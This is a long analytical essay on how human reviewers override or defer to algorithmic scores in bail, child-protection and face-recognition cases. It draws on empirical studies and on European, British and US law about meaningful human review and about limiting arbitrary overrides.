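Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not distinguish the two groups, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. These comparisons use a looser grouping than the headline 10%. Judges were placed in the better group unless the data showed, with at least 90% probability, that they were worse than the algorithm, so some of them may be no better than it.

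In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish relevant information that a judge may see but the software cannot, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse, from noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. The worse judges seem to have missed this distinction, and responding to either can feel like insight at the time.

### Where people did better

Child protection provides stronger evidence that people can improve on an algorithm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital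 admissions for injury, although the teams investigated the same share of reports as before.

The teams achieved this by choosing better among the reports, not by following the score. They investigated no more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed. A family with a violent past might score high even though the violent parent has moved out, and a visit there may do less good than one to a family whose troubles have just begun. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

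The trial assigned the tool at random, so it is good evidence that workers with the score did better than workers without it. The evidence that workers with the score also did better than the algorithm would have alone is weaker, because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide and Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have performed. They conclude that the workers probably did better, and that forcing them to investigate every high score would not have helped.

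A bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, also favoured the human judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history, in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. A 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the breakdown.

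| Judge's decision | System's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the system's recommendation reduced how often the judge disagreed with it, from about 30% of cases to 24%, but did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. The system on its own would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have been arrested again.

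The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the system would have required cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge required it 25% of the time. A harsher rule produces more false positives even if it ranks defendants as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin system might have matched the judge if officials had set its cutoff higher.

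The Wisconsin data are also interim and come from one judge, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). A newer trial in Utah may reveal more about private information. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that the Utah researchers have everything the judges could see when they decided, including the police's written grounds for the arrest.

### Why wrong results stand

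Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's result and discount evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong result despite contrary evidence, an error that ruling out corrects. It can also lead a reviewer to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, as pilots sometimes do in highly automated cockpits. Ruling in corrects this error. Difficult tasks and time pressure seem to worsen the bias, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review.

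People can also make the opposite error and ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found this aversion in forecasting, and automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact that someone could in principle find out. Bail decisions are forecasts, but a face match is closer to a diagnosis because the man in the photograph either is or isn't the culprit. Detectives may therefore be more prone to automation bias than judges.

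Reviewers often lack the information they need to catch a mistake. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing began. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders said little, so a fact missing from the report was very unlikely to reach the judge. Allegheny's workers were in a better position because they could look up information themselves.

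Fear of blame can keep a reviewer from correcting a wrong result even when she has the facts. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that a judge's mistakes, like a probation officer's, become visible only when she is lenient. A recommendation changes the judge's incentives because she can share the blame with whoever issued it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured the effect in Kentucky. Judges there already received a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk, without changing how officials calculated the risk. Before the law, about 90% of cases were at those levels, but judges released people without money bail in only 32% of them.

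Afterwards such releases rose by about 50%. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to know that these people were low risk, so better information can't explain this increase.

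Albright's explanation is that the legislature would now share the blame for a bad outcome, which protected judges. The evidence is consistent with this, but also with other explanations. Some judges may just have done what the legislature asked. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, treats a recommendation as a default that people are penalized for departing from, and blame is only one possible penalty.

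On any of these explanations, a recommendation to act harshly is especially hard to overrule. If a judge releases someone against advice and it turns out badly, the mistake is visible and the judge alone is responsible. Elections seem to add to the pressure. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but having to justify one's reasoning is probably different from being punished for a bad result.

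Overrides also don't benefit everyone equally. An earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2023), found that some judges followed the lenient recommendations more than others, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two causes from an even earlier version. Judges in whiter counties complied more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

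But discretion doesn't always widen racial gaps. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the Allegheny hotline in which following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between investigation rates for Black and white children, but the workers' judgement reduced it to 9%.

### Private information and absurd results

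Private information seems to help most when reviewers have a real source of it. The hotline workers had the family's records, and the child protection teams had the caller's account of what had just happened. Advisers at Georgia State University had the students themselves. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied five advisers who held 5,269 meetings with students in a programme that also used software to flag those at risk. They estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on things the software did not know, such as a student's money troubles. (Their test is one that skilled advisers should pass, but passing it doesn't prove skill.)

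A reviewer who meets the person also has to know which details matter. Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania met every prisoner, but their judgments predicted almost nothing. The better bail judges received the same kind of report as their colleagues but acted on different parts of it. Group discussion may help, because a social worker with a weak reason has to give it in front of four others. The child protection trial did not test this directly, because it did not assign people to teams at random.

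The bail averages, like those from probation, are a poor guide to manifestly absurd results, because very few of the recommendations that judges overruled can have been absurd. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) supports a power to override results when data errors or unusual facts make them unreliable.

The hotline fault comes closer, because a worker could open a file and show that a zero was false. Workers corrected for many wrong scores but followed most of the wrong labels, and nobody has worked out how many of those families needed no visit.

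Absurd results can go uncorrected for the same reasons as other wrong results. Someone still has to look for the alibi and then take responsibility for dropping the match. Taking responsibility is easier with a documented fact. If a released suspect turns out to be guilty, the detective can defend the decision by showing a time card that placed him at work, but not by citing a hunch.

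## What the law requires of human review

The law does not always require a detective to look at evidence that clears a suspect. Suppose a profiling system links a man to a robbery, and he offers a time card showing that he was at work 400 miles away. Whether anyone must consider the card depends on the kind of system, the country and how far the case has gone.

### Air passengers as the model

European Union law on air passengers sets out the duty of human review in the most detail. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send their booking records to a passenger information unit in each member state, which looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects, or with criteria officials set in advance. An official must then review each hit individually, "by non-automated means", before the unit can pass the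 case to the police.

A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of the scheme, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) reports that in 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that the software had been wrong about at least five in six of the people it identified. The Court thought some error was inevitable because nobody verifies the booking data and the software applies general criteria to it.

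The screening had already helped to find some dangerous passengers, so the CJEU did not conclude that it was useless. But the court held that the suitability of the whole system essentially depends on officials checking the hits properly. The review is therefore part of what makes the screening lawful, and a state whose officials forwarded every hit without checking it would lose much of its justification for screening everyone who flies.

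The judgment also requires member states to lay down clear and precise rules for how officials check hits. Each unit needs "objective review criteria" for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in a serious crime, and whether the software is discriminating. This is partly so that officials treat similar passengers alike. The CJEU did not list the criteria, but comparing a passenger's date of birth and passport number with the wanted person's would be an obvious one. Units must also document their reviews so that others can check whether the reviews were lawful.

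The reviewer's conclusion largely takes precedence over the automated result. If the reviewer finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the hit on. If the unit does pass it on, the police must consider the result of the review and, "where applicable", prefer it to the automated result. The CJEU didn't explain "where applicable", but the natural reading is that the reviewer prevails when the two conflict. The police must still make their own decision and can't act against a passenger only because of the automated result.

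A reviewer also needs to be able to find out why the software flagged someone. The CJEU ruled out systems that change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention or review, because it might be impossible to understand why such a system produced a hit. If an official doesn't know that a last-minute cash booking triggered the hit, he can't look for an innocent explanation of the booking. An alibi is unusual because it clears the person whatever triggered the hit.

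Even so, the reviewing official, who works from records, probably wouldn't see the time card. The passenger doesn't know about the review, so he would first mention the card to the police at the airport. The CJEU required the criteria to cover "exonerating" as well as "incriminating" circumstances, so a unit could add stop items, but not for shift records it doesn't hold.

One official's review can clear a passenger, but reopening a cleared passenger's record is much harder. If screening finds nothing against a passenger, the police can request the record later only if new circumstances justify it. For serious crime, they need objective material that supports a reasonable suspicion, while for terrorism it is enough that the data could help in a particular case. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority must approve the request first.

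### Decisions that software takes alone

Outside air travel, European law mainly regulates decisions in which no human takes a real part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

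An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having one body calculate the score and another make the decision. In the case behind the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

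The German court that referred the case saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could refuse to explain because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's description of lenders nearly always refusing applicants with poor scores.

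Police forces that call a match "only a lead" make much the same argument as SCHUFA. In Robert Dillon's case, one Florida agency ran the search and another sought the warrant, so each could describe the decision as the other's. The European ruling has no force in Florida, and it doesn't apply directly to European detectives, because the GDPR doesn't cover criminal investigations.

A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police profiling. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The wording is close enough to the GDPR's Article 22 that the SCHUFA reasoning may well apply here too. If so, it could affect Spain's VioGén, because officers keep about 95% of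 its risk levels, although they also interview the people involved and fill in the form themselves.

Article 11 helps the man with the time card only if the officer's part in the decision was a formality. Before an arrest, an officer has nearly always at least looked at the match, so the police will argue that the decision was not solely automated.

Britain has relaxed its own version of these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows organisations to make significant decisions by software alone in many more situations, as long as they tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, so the police still need explicit consent or legal authority before letting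 a face match alone decide anything significant.

The police can withhold the safeguards when necessary, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation. But they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is a sensible compromise when a suspect can't be warned in advance, although a suspect who doesn't know about the review can't offer evidence such as his time card.

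### What makes a review meaningful

All these rules depend on what counts as human involvement. Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations specifying what does and doesn't count.

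The Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that human review should be more than a token gesture. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority takes a similar view, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

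If the reviewer would have arrested the man with or without the time card, or had no power to drop the match after seeing the card, the review added nothing. By this standard, an officer who spends a minute on a match and can reject it may be more meaningfully involved than one who spends a day on the file under orders to arrest.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will require makers of high-risk systems to give reviewers suitable tools. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. That would allow an officer to drop the match after seeing the time card, but wouldn't require it.

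Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match does the most harm, the European Commission's text lifts this requirement if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

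Where the rule does apply, it could become a formality. According to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. The two checkers may also make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirmed 30% of lookalikes and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about 9% of lookalikes. But a face that fools one checker is likely to fool the other, so the true figure would be between 9% and 30%.

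The Court of Appeal in England considered a related argument in 2020, when Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept that this check excused the force from investigating whether the software was biased by race or sex, and noted that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

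English public law has an older rule that suits the time card better. A public body with discretion may adopt a policy, but it must still consider individual cases. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (House of Lords, 1970), officials had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. Lord Reid said a policy could be precise enough to amount to a rule, provided the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

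A police force that arrested everyone who scored above 0.9 and refused to hear objections would break this rule, and a time card would certainly count as new information. But the authority only has to listen with an open mind. British Oxygen lost its case because the officials had listened and were entitled to keep to their policy. The police would find it much harder to defend an arrest after hearing a sound alibi, because they also need reasonable grounds to suspect the man.

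### Acting on the output alone

Some European rules prohibit the authorities from relying on the output alone, even if a person makes the decision. Under the AI Act, the police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a live face match, as the European Commission's *Recital 35* explains. *Article 26(10)*, reproduced by myctrl.tools, applies the same prohibition to searches of recorded images. This rule is closest to what the man with the time card needs, because the police would have to find other evidence before arresting him. It doesn't specify what evidence, so they might well rely on a lineup.

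The AI Act also bans the use of AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. According to the European Commission's *Recital 42*, people should always be judged on their actual behaviour and not on predictions from characteristics such as nationality, debts or number of children. The ban doesn't apply to a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

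The word "solely" leaves a large gap. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* try to limit it by requiring any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". For example, a police tool that rates children as more likely to offend because a sibling or friend has a high score is likely to be illegal. The guidelines also warn that crime prediction can overlook crucial individual circumstances missing from the data, which is essentially Meehl's broken-leg problem.

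The Future of Privacy Forum emphasises that the ban is narrow and doesn't cover administrative offences, predictions about places or systems used only for national security. The forum also describes an investigation which found that OxRec, a Dutch probation tool used about 44,000 times a year, had misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec in a footnote to a passage on the benefits of such systems. It is unclear whether the ban could apply to a score like OxRec's, because a past conviction is a verifiable fact but is not linked to any new crime.

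None of this helps a man whom software has matched to a robbery, because the ban concerns predictions and the robbery has already happened.

Several of the AI Act's other duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that the 2026 amendment moved the start date for high-risk systems in policing and other listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

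| European duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Individual review of air-passenger hits | 2018 |
| Limits on solely automated decisions | 2018 |
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| No adverse police decision based solely on a live face match | 2 February 2025 |
| The same rule for searches of recorded images | 2 December 2027 |
| Power to override, and two-person verification | 2 December 2027 |

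The United States has no general right to human review. The police need probable cause to arrest someone, whatever kind of evidence they use. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court treated probable cause as a practical judgement about the totality of the circumstances, meaning everything the police know taken together. The Court has declined to express the standard as a percentage.

Michael Rich, a law professor, argued from this standard in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) that an algorithm's output can't be sufficient by itself. The law requires considering all the circumstances, but an algorithm uses only the data it receives. An officer may know something else that strengthens or removes the suspicion, so a person has to combine the output with what the police know. On this view, arresting the man without considering his time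 card would be a legal error, however accurate the software was.

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson thought the legal barrier was weaker. In *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), he pointed out that courts developed their rules for officers who knew little about the strangers they stopped. If a database can supply detailed information about a named person, officers have evidence specific to that person, unlike an old-fashioned criminal profile. Combined with an ambiguous observation, that evidence could easily justify a stop. Ferguson presented this more as a danger than a recommendation, and he noted that the same data could also help clear people.

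In *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* (2016), Ric Simmons argued that algorithms could judge suspicion more accurately than police officers, so fewer innocent people would be stopped and searched. He accepted that the law requires suspicion of the individual, but thought there were two ways to provide it. Designers could build facts about the person into the algorithm, or officers and judges could combine its result with such facts themselves. He also wanted the courts to state probable cause as a number.

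The three would probably agree about the time card, since it is an individual fact that the software never received. They differ over a case in which the police have a strong match, look for other evidence and find nothing that supports or contradicts the match. Rich's argument shows that someone must look for other evidence, but it doesn't clearly show that the match is insufficient if they find none.

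*Florida v. Harris* (2013) provides some support for Simmons. The Supreme Court held that an alert from a properly trained drug dog can justify searching a vehicle, as long as the defence can challenge the dog's reliability. Neither a dog nor face-search software can explain its result. But the dog sniffs one vehicle that an officer has already stopped, whereas a face search may compare millions of people. In the earlier worked example, the same software was right 83% of the time with a database of 100,000 faces and 5% of the time with 10 million. A court that accepted the match as probable cause in both cases would be ignoring the size of the database, which is the most important circumstance.

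Judge Meredith's ruling in Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit comes close to Rich's position, but it is an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. A similar Maryland law, in force since 2024, requires additional, independently obtained evidence before a face match can contribute to probable cause. A 2024 settlement in Detroit is more specific and bars the city's police from making arrests based only on a face match followed directly by a photo lineup.

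### Facts the officers left out

A judge who signs a warrant can consider only the circumstances the officer describes. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge a warrant if the officer had made false statements deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. Lower courts have extended this rule to facts officers left out. These courts add the missing facts to the application and ask whether it would still have shown probable cause.

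Courts don't use numbers for this, but the earlier examples show how it works. A reliable time card cut the chance of guilt from 60% to 0.6%, so a warrant that omitted it would fail. A relative's word cut the chance only to 43%, so a court might well uphold a warrant that left that out.

An eyewitness identification can keep a warrant valid in the same way. In *Wilson v. Russo* (2000), a New Jersey officer did not tell the judge that witnesses had described the robber as several inches taller than the suspect. A federal appeals court held that the officer should have disclosed this, but found that the application would still have shown probable cause with it included, mainly because a victim had picked the suspect from a set of photographs. This reasoning is risky when a face search produced the suspect, because the witness may be responding only to the same resemblance that the software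 found.

The *Franks* test also gives detectives a perverse reason not to investigate, because they have to tell the judge about the time card only if they phone the employer and hear about it. American courts have only partly dealt with this problem. In *Ricciuti v. New York City Transit Authority* (1997), a federal appeals court held that an officer who reasonably believes there is probable cause need not eliminate every plausible claim of innocence before making an arrest.

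Other courts have been stricter about evidence already in front of the officer. In *Kuehl v. Burtis* (1999), another appeals court held that an officer may not disregard plainly exculpatory evidence, even if the remaining evidence would otherwise be enough. In *Cozzi v. City of Birmingham* (2018), a court used similar reasoning to deny immunity to an officer in Alabama. Police had arrested a man who resembled a pharmacy robber in a photograph, although his arms were heavily tattooed and the robber had no visible tattoos. By the same reasoning, an officer holding the time card has to consider it, though an officer who has only heard that it exists may not have to.

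English rules put more of the burden on the police. Under the official code of practice on arrest, officers should take account of any available information that might dispel their suspicion, including the person's claims of innocence. Another code requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. Calling an employer 400 miles away is a reasonable line of inquiry. But breaking a code doesn't automatically make an arrest unlawful, so the man might still have to show that the officer lacked reasonable grounds.

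### What the flagged person can demand

A person can offer evidence that clears him, such as a time card, only after learning what he is suspected of. European law gives people fairly broad rights to such information for commercial scores. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In February 2025 the CJEU held, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that they are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the decision used their data, and that a complicated formula alone is not enough.

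For air passengers, the CJEU allowed the authorities to keep the criteria secret at first. But a passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. In court, the passenger and the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, although the authorities can withhold them from the passenger where state security is at risk. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, suggests that the Court thereby introduced a duty to notify people of positive matches. This duty would matter a great deal in practice because people can't correct a match they never learn about.

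American suspects often learn of the match only after their arrest. Someone arrested without a warrant is entitled to have a judge decide promptly, normally within 48 hours, whether there was probable cause. This right does not extend to arrests on a warrant, because the judge who issued the warrant already found probable cause based on the officer's application.

In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a sheriff holding someone on a valid warrant need not independently investigate every claim of innocence. Police in Texas had arrested Linnie McCollan on a warrant intended for his brother, who had used Linnie's identity. Linnie protested that they had the wrong man, but a sheriff's office held him over the New Year weekend before comparing him with a photograph of the wanted man and releasing him. The Court ruled that this didn't violate his constitutional right to due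 process, but left open whether a much longer detention would.

Once charges are filed, prosecutors must disclose evidence in the defendant's favour that could affect the outcome. The law is less settled on whether this includes details of the face search. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence extensive information about a search, including the software's error rates and the other candidates it returned. A defendant could use these to argue that the match was weak. The time card is stronger evidence, but the defendant usually has to get it from his employer himself.

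## Keeping overrides from becoming arbitrary

Suppose face-search software matches two men, each to a different robbery, and each man has a time card showing that he was at work. The detective on the first case drops the match, but the detective on the second makes an arrest. Nobody asks either detective to explain, so the second man can't find out why the same kind of evidence didn't help him.

An override, or a refusal to override, can be arbitrary in three ways. The reviewer may give no reason. Reviewers may treat similar cases differently, as these detectives did. Or the reason may be improper, as when a detective clears a man because they went to the same school, or a probation officer raises a woman's risk level because of her religion. The law professor Aziz Huq notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that an improper reason can make an American official's decision unlawful even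 if a proper reason would have justified it.

### The dispute over exceptions

Aristotle thought that every law sometimes gives the wrong result because lawmakers must write in general terms. His remedy was equity, which lets a judge fit the law to the case. In a passage quoted by Big Think, he compares equity to the lead ruler used by builders on the island of Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

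Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a modern version of this idea. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Software that learns from past cases can't do this, so Binns concludes that only human judgement can provide individual justice. But he recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that some people may get more of it than others. If detectives phoned the employers of office workers but not those of day labourers, only the office workers would have their cases judged on their merits.

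In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that applying general rules often gives better outcomes than deciding case by case. He traces the worry about such rules to a speaker in Plato's *Statesman* who thinks it impractical to tailor a rule to every individual but disgraceful not to do so where possible. According to the review *Generalizing Disability*, Schauer answers that generalisations are unavoidable and can be desirable. An officer who distrusts a nervous suspect is also generalising, from an unwritten, untested rule about nervous people.

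The two sides disagree less about alibis than they seem to. A detective who drops a match because of the man's time card is still generalising. He is applying a more detailed rule, that anyone with a sound record of being elsewhere is cleared, and he can apply it in the same way to the next man.

Huq's doubts are more practical. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one official took the trouble to look into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but denies that it justifies a general right to a human decision, because reviewers also introduce errors. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply,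 nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps grew too. (He concedes that differences alone don't prove that a system is flawed.)

Restricting review to people who have lost out would not remove the problem. Huq imagines undeserving claimants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, who would also ask for a review, and some of them would win. How much this matters depends heavily on what counts as a ground for review. In an invented example, a system flags 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Reviewers who may clear people for any reason clear 30 of the 50, but also 95 correctly flagged people. Reviewers who may act only on a record they have checked clear 20 of the 50, along with five correctly flagged people whose records were forged or mistaken.

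| Type of review | Wrongly flagged, not cleared | Rightly flagged, but cleared | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| On any ground | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| On checked records only | 30 | 5 | 35 |

Huq is right about reviews that allow an override for any reason, at least if both kinds of error are equally bad. But someone like Elizabeth Taylor would find it much harder to get through a review that required a checked record.

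Huq also gives a reason to treat findings about the past differently from forecasts. In one example, a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, but something may be wrong with the friend's eyesight, because what she sees should depend on what is there. Huq thinks this difference matters for deterrence, because punishing men who resemble robbers gives nobody a reason to avoid robbery if innocent lookalikes are punished too. A time card, like the friend's look at the screen, is supposed to depend on what actually happened. Huq doubts that this supports a general right to a human decision, partly because governments mostly use machine learning for forecasts. A face search, however, tries to establish who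 committed a past crime.

### Limiting the grounds

A closed list of grounds makes reviewers more likely to treat like cases alike, and it can exclude improper reasons. The Maryland Department of Juvenile Services uses a form with tick boxes for reasons such as a young person's marginal part in the offence. Nobody can list every relevant fact in advance, so the form also includes "other", with a compulsory explanation. This option covers unforeseen facts but also allows weak reasons that a closed list could exclude.

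There is little direct evidence that listing grounds for overrides improves decisions, and a bad ground affects everyone it covers, as the federal rule on sex offenders did. Listing kinds of proof is probably safer than listing particular facts. For example, "a record from an independent source showing that the person was elsewhere" would cover a time card, a prison register and a hospital file.

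Another safeguard is to require that an override be based on a checkable fact that is not already in the score. The National Institute of Corrections' *Can we override specific questions or general risk scores in the WRNA?* sets a similar rule for individual answers in a risk interview. Interviewers may override answers only to questions marked with an asterisk, and should do so only if the official record contradicts the answer, never because of their own perception.

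This mainly guards against improper reasons such as dislike, which a supervisor can't verify by looking up a record. The evidence for it is indirect, mainly the double counting that Cohen and colleagues found in federal overrides. People whose lives leave few records, such as a man who works for cash and has no time card, are at a disadvantage. Detectives can reduce that unfairness by looking for phone or camera records themselves instead of waiting for him to produce something.

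### Written reasons and second reviewers

Requiring written reasons prevents unexplained overrides and lets reviewers check later for inconsistency and improper grounds. In Ohio SACWIS, the state's child-protection software, a caseworker who raises a family to the "intensive" level must tick at least one ground and type an explanation of up to 2,000 characters before anyone can approve the assessment. This takes a few minutes, but the software can't distinguish a good explanation from a stock phrase. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

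Huq notes that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation. He adds that a system's designers have already built their reasons into it. But those are reasons for the general method, and the man with the time card wants to know why it should prevail in his case. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that explainability and answerability matter as well as correct results. Whoever arrests the man should be able to answer for the arrest.

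A second reviewer could catch all three kinds of arbitrariness. The National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges recommends in its juvenile detention checklist that a supervisor approve every override (NCJFCJ, 2021). The best evidence on this comes from Maricopa County, Arizona, where staff score young people whom the police bring in and must normally detain those who score above a cutoff. Since 28 April 2008, an officer who wants to detain someone who scores below the cutoff has had to call the supervisor on duty and explain why.

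The results are not encouraging. *An Impact Evaluation of Three Strategies Created to Reduce Disproportionate Minority Contact* (Rodriguez and Eells, 2013) found that staff still detained about 35% of low-scoring youths each year, and 43% in 2012. Part of the final rise may come from a new scoring form, introduced in September 2010, that raised the cutoff from 12 points to 15. Such detentions had been falling since 2001 and the study had no comparison county, so any fall around 2008 may have had other causes. Most staff thought the requirement had made little difference, and one estimated that supervisors agreed with the officer 95% of the time.

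That figure may have an innocent explanation, since officers may stop making weak requests if they know they'll have to defend them. To find out, the county would have to count the requests that officers considered but dropped. Another possible explanation is that supervisors share the officers' view of what justifies detention. A staff member called it "absolutely appropriate" to hold a youth who had been skipping school, breaking curfew and disrespecting his parents, so that the probation officer could speak to the judge. Arizona's standards reserve detention for protecting the public or preventing flight, so this was probably not a proper reason.

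Rodriguez and Eells credit the approval rule with reducing racial and ethnic differences for Latino and Native American youths. Their data only partly support this. In 2007, before the rule began, Native American youths stopped being more likely than white youths to be in discretionary detention. Starting in 2009, Latino youths were less likely than white youths to be detained, but Black youths remained more likely.

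Supervisors in Maricopa heard the officer's conclusion along with the evidence. It would be better if the second reviewer read the evidence first and wrote down a decision before learning what the officer wants. Green cites research in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion, and the same might be true of a colleague's suggestion. The main drawback is that two people have to read the file properly.

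### Making some overrides easier than others

Maricopa required a supervisor's approval to detain a low-scoring youth but not to release one. Making overrides easier in the person's favour doesn't eliminate arbitrary decisions, but it makes more of them lenient. In the example of 1,000 flagged people, review on any ground cleared 30 people who had been wrongly flagged, but it also wrongly cleared 95 others. This would be worthwhile only if wrongly flagging someone were more than about three times as bad as wrongly clearing someone.

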